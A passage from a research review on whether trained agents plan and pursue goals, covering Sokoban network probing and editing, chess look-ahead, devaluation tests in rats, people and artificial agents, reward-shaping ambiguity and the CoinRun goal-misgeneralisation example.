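| Layer | Agent's path: probe | Agent's path: random | Box route: probe | Box route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked better than one might expect. Their results for the agent's path had standard deviations above 30 percentage points, so some of them must have driven the agent off the short path quite often. The most convincing result is for box routes in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked, and the weakest is for box routes in the first layer. The "never" edits also accounted for much of the success in changing the agent's path, which fell sharply when the researchers left them out. After successful edits, the rest of the decoded plan usually changed to match the long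 route. These edits change how the agent gets to the targets, and the experiment did not test whether it could be redirected to a new goal.

### Habit or candidate plans

An agent with fixed habits would behave predictably without planning, and a probe might be able to decode its future moves from whatever activity triggers the habits. The edits are partial evidence against this explanation, because changing the arrows changes the agent's route. But an agent could also pick a route by a fixed rule, store it and follow it without considering any others, and editing the stored route would redirect that agent too.

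Bush and colleagues address this better in a less prominent experiment, for which they made 200 more levels with the corridor trap. The agent solved none of them without waiting. In one version of the edit, they changed only the target square at the entrance, adding the weights for the agent stepping through it into the corridor. In the second layer, this often led the agent to push the nearby box out of the way and solve the level, even though the edit did not touch the arrows for that box. Adding a future step had changed the push that would have blocked it, as one would expect if the agent checks the parts of its plan against each other. The edit worked much less well in the third layer, so the check probably happens earlier.

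The arrows also appear in levels with no player on the board, where there is no behaviour to predict. They still formed routes from boxes to targets, although these routes sometimes disappeared later. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through an episode, the agent found another route in all five of their examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent switched to it in three of five examples and kept to the old route in the other two. The researchers suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for others.

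Bush and colleagues describe their evidence for the evaluation step as qualitative, and it consists largely of selected examples from levels they designed by hand. An arrow that appears and then vanishes may be a plan the agent considered and rejected, or an early, inaccurate estimate that later ticks corrected. The examples don't show how often the agent drops a bad route or why.

### A failed search for the value of a plan

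Another team trained its own DRC and came to a more sceptical view of evaluation. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a probe could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They then edited single squares in difficult standard levels. Their edit adds just enough of w to bring the probe's score up to a chosen strength α:

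g′ = g + w × max(0, α − w·g) / |w|²

Edits to a box's direction worked 49.3% of the time on average, and edits to the agent's direction only 7.1%. Many edits failed because the agent tended to ignore those that would have trapped a box. If an edit counts as successful when at least one of the three alternative directions works, the success rate rises to 82.5% for boxes but only 20.7% for the agent's direction. The rate for the agent's direction is far below the 90% or more that Bush and colleagues achieved by editing whole paths in simple levels.

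This team uses a stricter term, *search*, for generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They tried to train a probe to find the value of each plan, but failed. They also found no correlation between how much thinking time a level needed and how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

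Early in a level, the agent sometimes gives itself more time to plan by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Its decoded plan was worse than usual at the start of such a circle and improved faster during it. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start of the level eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. Waiting and circling therefore seem to serve the same purpose, so the benefit of waiting is unlikely to be an accident of the experiment.

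### The circuit that extends and prunes routes

Looking at the network's weights can settle much of the disagreement about evaluation. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 of the network's channels and identified 59 that carry the plan. Each layer holds 32 numbers for each square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board. One channel, for instance, is active on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

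A route develops in four stages:

1. Connections from the input activate the path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Other connections copy that activity one square further in the same direction, forward from the box and backward from the target. Weaker connections start a turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The copying connections carry it back along the route, which erases the last few squares and lets another direction take over.
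4. Where several directions are active on one square, each channel suppresses the others until the strongest wins.

The copying connections encode where a push will move a box, so they amount to part of a model of the environment, even though nobody designed the network to contain one or trained it to predict the next board.

The third stage is the best evidence for evaluation in any of this work, because the researchers tested it by intervention. They collected cases from 512 levels in which activity on a planned square had dropped by more than half just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Forcing the neighbour to be positive prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold plans for the distant future, and in 48.9% for channels that hold the next ten or so moves. The researchers attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative activity in those channels, including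 the competition between directions. They also tested this competition by removing the suppressing connections in a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active.

Erasing what the 59 path channels carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Reading the channels directly also helps explain why the earlier edits worked poorly. The probes had given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan, and editing the channels for the agent's movement raised the success rate from 20.7% to 53.2%. The higher figure is probably still too low, because those channels affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included steps when it was.

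When two routes would work, the network normally prefers the shorter one because it connects first. Nothing in the path channels measures a route's length. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route, and set its starting activity so that each was two squares from completion. It took the longer one. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one two, it took the shorter one. The longer route's six extra pushes reduce the reward by at least 0.6, which a proper action value would reflect. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activity in these channels to an action value because it decides between routes, but they acknowledge that it doesn't represent discounted reward. This may be why the 2024 value probe found nothing.

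The agent therefore meets the second condition in a limited way. It abandons routes that it predicts will run into an obstacle, but nobody has shown that it predicts how much reward each workable route would bring and picks the best. The evidence that it forms plans and acts on them is much stronger. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and copying connections in four more networks trained from different random starting points. They still can't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes which route it picks.

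### Other Sokoban networks

The DRC's layout suits Sokoban unusually well because each part of its memory corresponds to a square and each update spreads information to neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues also tested a ResNet, a network without memory that processes the board in 24 successive blocks. Its arrows for boxes became more accurate up to about the tenth block and its arrows for the agent up to about the sixteenth, as if it planned the boxes' routes first and then its own. But in two of the four levels they illustrate, it had no workable plan by the tenth block. Taufeeque and colleagues also found a plan that influenced behaviour in their ResNet, but their results on improving the plan with extra time and on walking in circles did not hold for the ResNet. Bush and colleagues consider it an open question whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

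### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program whose policy network proposes moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied that network on tactical puzzles with a single best line of play that is hard to find without thinking ahead. They replaced the network's activity at individual squares and measured how much its preference for the correct move changed. The change was unusually large for squares to which pieces would move later in the best line. Cutting a single connection through which the network passes information between squares also had an unusually large effect.

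This is evidence that future moves influence the present one. However, Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network evaluates several lines and compares them. They also chose positions where look-ahead was likely. Cruz (2025) extended the analysis in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and reported that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, although this varies greatly between positions.

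A working look-ahead mechanism does not always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner's analyses on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead fails there or works but doesn't decide the move. It concludes that learned priors, meaning general preferences about moves, override the look-ahead. A researcher who used the look-ahead to predict the network's choice in such a position would predict the wrong move.

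### Foraging and driving

Evidence from more open-ended environments is thinner. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents to survive in a large arena with food, water and predators. Each agent saw only a small part of the arena at a time. The agents first explored in widening loops and later returned directly to places where they had found food. They preferred patches where they had eaten less and avoided those where they had met more predators. The researchers call this behavior "planning-like", and they measure how far ahead an agent plans by training a decoder to predict its future position from its memory.

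A decoder of that kind can succeed for reasons unrelated to planning. An animal or agent's position is predictable if it keeps walking in the same direction or follows a habitual route. The decoders were also trained on the first three quarters of each episode and tested on the last quarter, so any slow drift within an episode could affect both parts. Some of the agents had extra training to output their own position, so it is less surprising that their memory contained it. The choice of patches is better evidence that the agents weigh up their options, but stored values for remembered places could produce the same preferences. Separating these explanations would require edits like those in Sokoban, such as changing the memory to represent a patch as depleted and checking whether the agent heads for another one.

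*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* applies Bush's approach to simulated driving, with policies trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning. Planning on the road requires predicting what other cars will do, but the probes showed that before near-collisions, information about the dangerous vehicle often appeared in the policies' activity too late. The policies also drove worse when other vehicles were removed at random, even though this should have made driving easier, which suggests that they had partly relied on those vehicles as irrelevant cues.

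When the researchers edited a policy's activity to correct a mistaken prediction about another car, the decoded plan for its own car shifted towards a safer path. The policies can therefore adjust a plan to a prediction, even though the prediction often comes too late to be useful. But a probe read this safer path from the network, so the result doesn't show that the car would drive more safely.

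## Devaluation tests for goal-directed action

Researchers could find and edit the Sokoban agent's plan because they could read and change everything inside the network. Psychologists who wanted to know whether a rat presses a lever to get the food had only its behaviour as evidence, so they made the food worthless to the rat and checked whether it kept pressing.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and also gave them another food that did not depend on pressing. Then, away from the lever, they let some of the rats eat the pellets and injected them afterward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. They repeated this until those rats ate far fewer pellets. The other rats were not made nauseous after eating the pellets. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it delivered nothing,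 and the rats that had learned to avoid the pellets pressed it less than the others.

### What each control rules out

Later experiments often train two actions for two outcomes. A rat might press one lever for pellets and another for sugar water, then eat its fill of one of them just before the test. Each part of the procedure removes a simpler explanation for a drop in pressing:

- The devaluation happens away from the levers. A rat that fell ill while pressing could come to avoid the lever itself, whatever it knew about the food.
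- The test delivers neither outcome. Otherwise a rat could press, receive food it no longer wanted and learn from that to press less, which an agent with nothing but stored action values can also do.
- The other lever's outcome keeps its value. Nausea or a full stomach might make a rat less active in general, and pressing would then fall on both levers. Rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens did behave like this after eating their fill of one food.
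- Half the rats lose one outcome and half lose the other, so a liking for one lever or one food cannot produce the result.
- The experimenter offers the food directly to check that the rat no longer wants it.

Increasing an outcome's value has the opposite effect. When experimenters paired one of two flavours with sugar after training, thirsty rats came to favour the action that had produced that flavour, a preference that general sluggishness could not explain.

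In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues set out the test's two criteria for goal-directed action. The agent must know that the action causes the outcome, and it must decide whether to act by evaluating the outcome against its current needs. An action that stops after the outcome is devalued meets both criteria. An action that continues fails at least one, but the test doesn't show which.

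An animal may keep responding after devaluation because it has not learned that the outcome is now worth less to it. Rats that had learned to press a lever for pellets while hungry did not press less when they were no longer hungry, unless they had previously eaten the pellets when not hungry. Rats without that experience may still have known that pressing the lever produced pellets.

### One choice, three agents

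Suppose an agent chooses between left and right, with no discounting. Left leads to room X and then to outcome A, worth 10. Right leads to room Y and then to outcome B, worth 6. Three agents have learned this, and all of them go left.

The experimenter now places each agent directly at A, where it finds that A is worth 0. The cached-value agent stores only Q(left) = 10 and Q(right) = 6. It has not gone left since the change, so neither value has changed and it still chooses left.

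The successor-representation agent stores how often each action leads to each outcome, and separately what each outcome is worth:

- Q(left) = 1 × 0 + 0 × 6 = 0
- Q(right) = 0 × 0 + 1 × 6 = 6

It switches to right. The model-based agent stores single steps (left to X, X to A, and so on) and follows them forward when choosing. It gets the same two numbers and also switches.

Next, the experimenter restores A to 10 and swaps the exits, so that X leads to B and Y leads to A. The agents learn about the swap by starting in X or Y, never at the original choice. The model-based agent updates the two stored steps, works out that left now leads to B and right to A, and switches to right. The successor-representation agent corrects its predictions for X and Y. But it stores its prediction for left separately, still predicts that left leads to A, and can correct this only by going left again.

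| Agent | Left and right after A drops to 0 | Choice | Left and right after the exits swap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | 10 and 6 | Left | 10 and 6 | Left |
| Successor representation | 0 and 6 | Right | 10 and 6 | Left |
| Model-based | 0 and 6 | Right | 6 and 10 | Right |

Passing a devaluation test rules out an agent that stores a single total value for each action. It shows that the agent's choice depends on some information about the particular outcome and on that outcome's current value, but not that the agent looked ahead when it chose.

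The training rule behind such an agent can be very simple. Carvalho and colleagues give the error that trains the successor representation, which for outcome A is

δ(A) = [1 if the new state is A, otherwise 0] + γM(s′, A) − M(s, A)

where M(s, A) is the predicted number of discounted visits to A from state s. This is the TD error with a visit to A in place of reward. As *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* points out, choices that look model-based may therefore come from computations much like model-free ones. Agents that group reliable actions into chains are another possibility. According to Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023), in *Navigation through the complex world*, such agents also adapt quickly to devaluation, because the new value only has to pass back through a few subgoals.

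### What people do after rewards or routes change

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) ran both tests on people in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. As Carvalho and colleagues describe the design, participants first learned two sequences of states, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, where either the final amounts or the routes to them had been swapped, depending on the condition. Finally, they chose between the two starting points, which they had not seen since the change.

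A planner should adapt when either the reward amounts or the routes are swapped, while a cached-value learner should adapt to neither change. A mixture of the two should adapt equally well to both. People adapted to both changes but did significantly better when the amounts were swapped. The successor representation predicts this difference, and people's success with the swapped routes suggests that they also did some planning.

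A planner that learns new rewards faster than new routes would show the same difference. To rule out this explanation, the researchers used a subtler change of reward. In the example above, suppose Y has a second exit to an outcome C, worth 0, so the agent always leaves Y for B. If C then becomes worth 20, the best first move is to go right. A planner that learns of the new reward should find this move. But the successor representation describes where the agent used to go, and C hardly appears in it, so the agent still values going right at 6 and goes left. People did about as badly after this kind of change as after a change of route, although only rewards had changed.

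Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine planning with a successor representation, which introduces "a subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". The results are evidence against a planner that merely learns routes slowly, but weaker evidence against one that saves effort by ignoring branches it has found worthless, because that planner would also overlook C.

### Insensitivity read as habit

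Most research with the test has concerned failures. Rats press less for a devalued food after moderate training, but they often keep pressing after much longer training. Psychologists interpreted this continued pressing as a habit, in which the sight of the lever triggers the press regardless of what pressing now brings. Carvalho and colleagues recount an influential explanation from 2005, in which the brain runs a model-based and a model-free system and follows whichever estimate is more certain. On this account, long training makes the model-free system's stored values reliable, so the brain comes to follow them.

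Brain lesion experiments support some such division. Mugan and colleagues cite several in which rats with a disrupted dorsolateral striatum stayed sensitive to devaluation. But even healthy rats do not always become insensitive after extensive training. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many experiments, including a classic one with two actions and two foods, have found no habit after such training. De Wit and colleagues report that giving rats a choice of actions during training can prevent habits altogether. This is a problem for the test, because its results are convincing only when the rats have a second action.

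Insensitivity to devaluation can also depend on context. In *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats*, experimenters tested the same rats in the place where they had trained, in a place they associated with ordinary chow and in one they associated with junk food. After filling up on one food, the rats pressed the lever for that food less than the other lever in the first two places. In the junk-food context they pressed both levers about equally, and their total pressing was no lower. They still knew which lever earned which food, since they used that knowledge in the other two places. A researcher who tested them only in the junk-food context could have mistaken the result for a permanent loss of goal-directed control.

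Poor knowledge of which response earns which outcome can also make people keep responding for devalued outcomes. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often do this, and earlier work had treated it as a sign of overactive habits. De Wit and colleagues point to an experiment in which this tendency was related to how well patients knew which response earned which outcome, but not to how well they knew which response went with which cue. Those patients may have had ordinary habits but weak knowledge of the consequences of their responses.

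### Five attempts to create habits in people

If repetition builds habits, longer training should make people less sensitive to devaluation. By 2018 only one published experiment had shown this, a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues of 31 people in a brain scanner. De Wit and colleagues tried to show the same effect five times between 2011 and 2016, using larger groups, and failed every time.

In the first experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. A signal on the left or right of the screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side. One group practised each signal twice and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist's electrodes and told the students so. The group with more practice was no more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal. The result was the same with loud noises instead of shocks, and in a task with rewards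 instead of threats.

The last two experiments repeated Tricomi's task. People pressed keys for two snacks over either one day or three, then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough. In the last experiment, people in the one-day group had made about 2,100 presses on average, and those in the three-day group about 11,400. Pressing for the devalued snack then fell relative to pressing for the other snack by 1.41 presses per second in the one-day group and 1.39 in the three-day group.

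The experimenters added a faster test that showed each picture for less than a second and required people to press only for the snack they still wanted. People pressed about 22 times out of 27 for that snack and fewer than 3 times for the other, and training again had no effect. The three-day group agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to", so practice may have made pressing feel more automatic without making it inflexible.

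De Wit and colleagues caution that much longer training might still have produced habits, and they cite a diary study in which an everyday habit took 66 days on average to form. Their main conclusion is that, in people, the devaluation test seems to measure mostly the strength of goal-directed control. The two-step task is no better as a measure of habit, because people's model-free scores on it did not predict insensitivity to devaluation, although their model-based scores did predict sensitivity.

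### Habit, or a snack that people still wanted

Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*, repeated Tricomi's task with 306 people in four laboratories and again found no effect of training duration in any of their five samples. On average, people pressed less for the devalued snack, but a statistical model divided them into 94 who had adjusted to the devaluation and 212 who had changed little or not at all. The second group made up 68% of participants after one day of training and 71% after three.

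Pool and colleagues suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that most people have them after one day and extra training cannot add more. In an exploratory analysis of the 199 people who had completed questionnaires, longer training did reduce sensitivity to devaluation among those with little anxiety and worry, while more anxious people seemed insensitive from the start.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *The evaluation of devaluation*. Many of the "habitual" participants may still have wanted the snack. They knew they would not have to eat it during the test, and they could have been saving it for later or pressing out of boredom. The laboratories had checked that average liking for the snack fell, but the average can fall a long way even if some people's liking hardly changes.

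To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and made one of the outcomes cost money after training. Among 107 students, 71 clearly adjusted their pressing (the sensitive group) and 36 adjusted less. The sensitive group included 77% of the students trained for three days but only 56% of those trained for one, the opposite of what a habit account predicts. Even the less sensitive students mostly pressed less for the outcome that now cost money. The researchers also found that the classification could be badly wrong. Some students never pressed for the devalued outcome during the test but counted as insensitive because they had pressed so rarely beforehand that their rate could hardly fall.

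The students who still liked the devalued outcome more had adjusted less, with a correlation of 0.32 between the strength of the devaluation and the change in pressing. Reanalysis of the earlier snack data gave correlations of 0.20 for Pool's participants and 0.28 for those in a separate replication with brain scans. These correlations are too small to show that weak devaluation accounts for most of the insensitive participants, although imprecise ratings of liking would weaken any correlation. The switch to money is better evidence, but it changed both the kind of reward and the way people learned that it had lost its value. A group that received the original snack procedure in the same laboratory would have separated the effects of these two changes. Even so, a person who keeps pressing may still want the outcome, so this needs to be checked before the test is used to call anyone habitual.

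Experiments can reveal habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) moved the training into a phone game and found that longer training reduced sensitivity to devaluation. Yet the most engaged players, who trained and earned more, were more likely to stay goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) limited the time people had to respond. People who had practised one set of responses for longer were biased towards it when they answered within about a second, but the bias had largely gone at around three seconds. This suggests that practice builds automatic responses, and that people override them when they have time.

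However, the bias appeared when people had to switch between two sets of responses, not when an outcome lost its value. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) compared the two approaches and got different results. In a devaluation test, the right response to a devalued outcome is to do nothing, and hurried people tended to do nothing even when the outcome was still worth having. A slow or hesitant participant can therefore look goal-directed. The other classic test reverses the link between action and outcome, so that responding prevents the reward. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found that this test did not detect habit formation in people either.

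### Getting the news to a trained network

An animal that falls ill after eating a food can learn that the food has lost its value. A network with frozen weights and no reward input has no way to learn that its goal has lost value, so it would behave like the robot that keeps driving to the dock after someone has switched off the reward. The trained Sokoban agent would therefore fail a devaluation test even though it forms plans and acts on them. Its failure, like that of the rats that had never eaten the pellets while full, would not be evidence about how it chooses actions.

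The experimenter could let the weights change again during the devaluation phase, training the agent at A with a reward of 0. Unlike the separate stored numbers in the worked example, a network's weights are shared across many situations, so learning at A can also change the agent's preference at the first choice, perhaps only because the two places look alike. To control for this, the experimenter can use counterbalancing, as with the rats, by training a second agent for which right leads to A and then devaluing A for both. If both agents turn away from left, the change has nothing to do with where left leads. The experimenter should also turn off any replay of past experience during training, because replaying old trips to A with updated values could lower the value of left without any look-ahead at the moment of choice.

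A network trained by meta-reinforcement learning can learn that an outcome has lost its value without any change to its weights, if reward is one of its inputs. The experimenter places it at A, lets it observe a reward of 0 and then returns it to the start. This is the closest match to the animal test, but the result depends on the network's training. If outcomes often lost their value in this way during training, the network may have learned "after a zero at A, go right" as a fixed response, much as a latent-state learner does in the two-step task. If they never did, the network could fail simply because a visit to A on its own is too unfamiliar for it to interpret. A compromise is to vary the rewards and routes of many outcomes during training but hold back some combinations for the test.

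Experimenters can tell a language model that "A is now worthless", as they have done with people. This is quick, and they can check that the model understood by asking it what A is worth. But if the same prompt also states that left leads to A, choosing right shows only that the model can combine two sentences. The test is more informative when the model learned where left leads from its own actions and their results. As a rough counterpart to time pressure, experimenters can make the model answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, and compare its choices with those it makes after reasoning. A well-practised response might appear only in the immediate answers.

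The last option is to edit the network's activity so that it represents A as worthless. This doesn't depend on the network learning that A has lost its value, but it requires someone to have found where the network represents that value. The edit might also change the agent's action directly, rather than by changing how much it values A. If the edit works through A's value, it should make the agent less likely to choose left when left leads to A, and less likely to choose right when right does.

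Whichever devaluation method the experimenter uses, the agent needs a test equivalent to the rat's final meal. With A and B both directly in front of it, an agent that has learned that A is now worth less should choose B. If it still takes A, the devaluation has failed and its choice between left and right is uninformative.

### Devaluation experiments on artificial agents

Researchers have run devaluation schedules on simulated agents to test theories about animals. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) describes an agent that earned a reward of 1 by pressing a lever and then entering the food tray. After training, the food's reward became −1, as if it had been poisoned. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) uses the human task in which either the rewards or the routes swap. The 2011 agent had a habitual and a goal-directed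 process by design, so its behaviour tests whether that theory fits rats, not what ordinary training would produce in a network without that design.

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (November 2026), Schulz and Scheuber propose, but have not run, a devaluation experiment to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour, weak goal-directed control and excessive habit. They would train two identical copies of an agent to earn rewards by responding to cues, one briefly and one at length. They would then devalue an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and test both copies without feedback. The table gives their predictions for an agent that keeps responding for the devalued outcome.

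| Explanation | When the agent is insensitive | Its knowledge of which response earns what | After silencing the pathway from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | After brief and long training alike | Poor | Still insensitive |
| Excessive habit | Only after long training | Intact | Sensitive again |

The knowledge test improves on much of the human work because it checks the first criterion separately. The silencing test matters most for language models, because their training text includes descriptions of habits. A model might show more "habit" after long training because published descriptions of the experiment report that pattern. Schulz and Scheuber demonstrated the general problem using an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after prompts describing traumatic events and fell after a relaxation exercise. When asked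 what a person would score after reading the same texts, three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes. The original result could therefore reflect either an anxiety-like state or a continuation of familiar text.

A devaluation experiment would include a copy of the model that reads a description of the training history but is never trained on it. If this copy behaves like the trained copies, the training may have contributed nothing beyond what a description could. Silencing a pathway avoids this problem because the text the model reads stays the same.

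However, silencing requires an agent whose habitual and goal-directed parts can be told apart, and ordinary training does not guarantee one. Some designers build the separation in. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, describe a language-model agent that scores each possible action as

U = w_G × Q + w_H × H

where Q is how well the action's imagined consequences serve the current goal, H is the strength of the habit, and the two weights add up to 1. Setting w_H to zero would silence the habits completely. But the agent draws its habits from a prepared list of 571 everyday behaviours and does not form them by repetition, so it could not show whether long training creates them.

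Schulz and Scheuber also cite GPT-3's choices in the two-step task as a sign that a language-model agent can learn in a goal-directed way, although GPT-3 could have made those choices without planning. An agent with a successor representation would also pass their own test as goal-directed without planning, because it would know which response earns which outcome and would stop responding after devaluation. Swapping the routes as well as the rewards would show that it doesn't plan. This second test is easy to add with an artificial agent, because the experimenter can save the agent at the end of training and give one copy the devaluation and another the swap. A rat can take both tests only in sequence, and the first may change how it behaves in the second.

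## What a learned objective is and how one could be found

A devaluation experiment starts with an outcome that the experimenter has picked in advance, such as sugar pellets. Someone looking for a trained agent's learned objective usually can't name the outcome beforehand, and first has to decide what would count as an objective. Researchers work with three definitions:

- *Best-fitting reward*: the reward function that best explains the agent's behaviour.
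- *Persistent outcome*: the outcome that the agent still brings about when circumstances change.
- *Editable target*: an internal representation that redirects the agent when someone edits it, while leaving its skill intact.

### A thermostat, a memorised route and an agent with several goals

A thermostat set to 20 degrees has an objective by all three definitions. A reward for keeping the room at 20 degrees explains when it turns the heating on. If somebody opens a window, it heats for longer and brings the room back to 20. Turning the dial to 23 edits one setting, and the thermostat then holds the new temperature just as well. But a candle under the sensor will keep the heating off while the room freezes, because the thermostat maintains the sensor reading, not the temperature of the room. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes applying the distinction between syntax and semantics,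 from linguistics and logic, to goal representations. The number on the dial belongs to the syntax. The semantics concern what that number refers to, which the candle helps to reveal.

A robot that has only memorised the turns through a maze has no separate internal goal that someone could edit to redirect it. A reward for reaching the exit explains its behaviour perfectly when it starts from the usual place, but if someone moves its starting point, it walks into walls. Rewriting the whole list of turns could send it somewhere else, but the person rewriting the list would have to work out the new route.

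Langosco and colleagues measured this difference in a small grid world. They calculated how likely each path was for an agent heading for some square of the grid, and for a "device", a policy without a goal. A path from the usual start to the usual goal had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. When the start moved, this probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised the route and acted randomly elsewhere, and 0.9999 for a policy that still navigated to the goal's old position. Both policies can produce the same path from the usual start, so this measure can't distinguish them until the environment changes.

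An agent with several goals might head for cheese when the cheese is near and for the top-right corner of the maze otherwise. A single reward function can describe this by rewarding both, in amounts that depend on the distance to the cheese, but every further quirk in the agent's behavior needs another term. The table compares the three systems.

| System | Best-fitting reward | Persistent outcome | Editable target |
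|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room at 20 degrees | Sensor reading of 20 | The dial setting |
| Memorised route | Reaching the exit | None once the start moves | None, only a list of turns |
| Agent with several goals | One complicated function | Depends on the situation | Possibly one per goal, each effective only in some situations |

### Many reward functions for one behaviour

Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour doesn't determine its reward function. Doubling every reward, for instance, leaves the best action in every state unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a much larger family of equivalent functions. Let Φ assign any number, called a potential, to each state. The best policy stays the same if the reward R becomes

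R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues studied *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards during training to guide a learner. They proved that additions of this form never change the best policy, and that any other addition can change it unless one assumes more about the environment.

The robot that drives to its charging dock is an example of how different two equivalent functions can look. Its discount factor is 0.9. Let the potentials be 8.1 for the back room, 9 for the corridor, 10 for the doorway and 0 for the dock, where the episode ends.

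| Step | Original reward | Addition | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back room to corridor | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 | 0 |
| Corridor to doorway | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| Doorway to dock | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Corridor to back room | 0 | 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71 | −1.71 |
| Doorway to corridor | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9 | −1.9 |

Under the new reward function, the robot earns no reward for reaching the dock and loses points for going back. In the corridor, the action values were 9 for forward and 7.29 for back, and they are now 0 and −1.71. The gap is still 1.71, so the robot behaves identically. An observer could conclude either that it seeks the dock or that it avoids going back.

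The two functions agree because the additions cancel along any path. Each state's potential is added to the total when the robot arrives and subtracted when it leaves, with the same discount. This leaves only the starting state's potential, which is subtracted from the total of every path that begins there.

The ambiguity remains even when the agent is noisy and its occasional mistakes reveal how much it prefers one action to another. In the idealised form of reinforcement learning that Xu and colleagues considered, the policy depends only on the difference between the action value and the state value. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both, so the difference stays the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for such agents in a fixed environment, the remaining ambiguity consists of shaping and any change to the rewards in situations that never occur. An agent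 that has met only red doors could therefore have any reward for blue ones.

Action values contain more information about the reward than behaviour does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that they determine the reward uniquely when it depends only on the state and the action. At the doorway, the value of going forward is 10 under the original reward function and 0 under the shaped one. Nothing follows that step, so its reward must equal its value. Someone who found genuine action values inside a network could therefore recover a reward function that behaviour alone doesn't determine, if they also knew the discount factor and how the environment works. An actor's preferences wouldn't be enough, because they don't predict reward.

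### What changing the environment adds

No change to the building can reveal which of the two reward functions the robot has. If somebody locks the doorway, every path earns 0 under the original function, so the robot has no reason to prefer any of them. Under the shaped function, a robot in the corridor could shuttle to the back room and return forever, losing 1.71 on every second step, for a discounted total of −1.71 / (1 − 0.81) = −9. It could also go to the doorway and push at the locked door, losing 1 on every step after the first, which also totals −9, so it again has no preference. An observer who had summarised the shaped function as "dislikes going back" would wrongly expect the robot to wait at the door, so the ambiguity matters when guessing at motives, even though it is harmless for predicting behaviour.

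Langosco and colleagues, following Amin and Singh, distinguish harmless ambiguity from cases in which two reward functions agree in every situation observed so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" are such a pair.

In principle, an experimenter who can design new environments can identify an agent's goal from its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* explains that this works only if the agent observes everything, always acts optimally and generalises perfectly. According to the paper, these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents. Without them, a lack of skill or a false belief can look like a different goal. For example, a robot that wrongly believes the doorway to the dock is locked will seem not to care about reaching the dock.

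### The agents that ignored the moved coin

In 2021, Langosco and colleagues showed that agents in a changed environment can keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal, which they called *goal misgeneralisation*. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging enemies and obstacles as skilfully as before.

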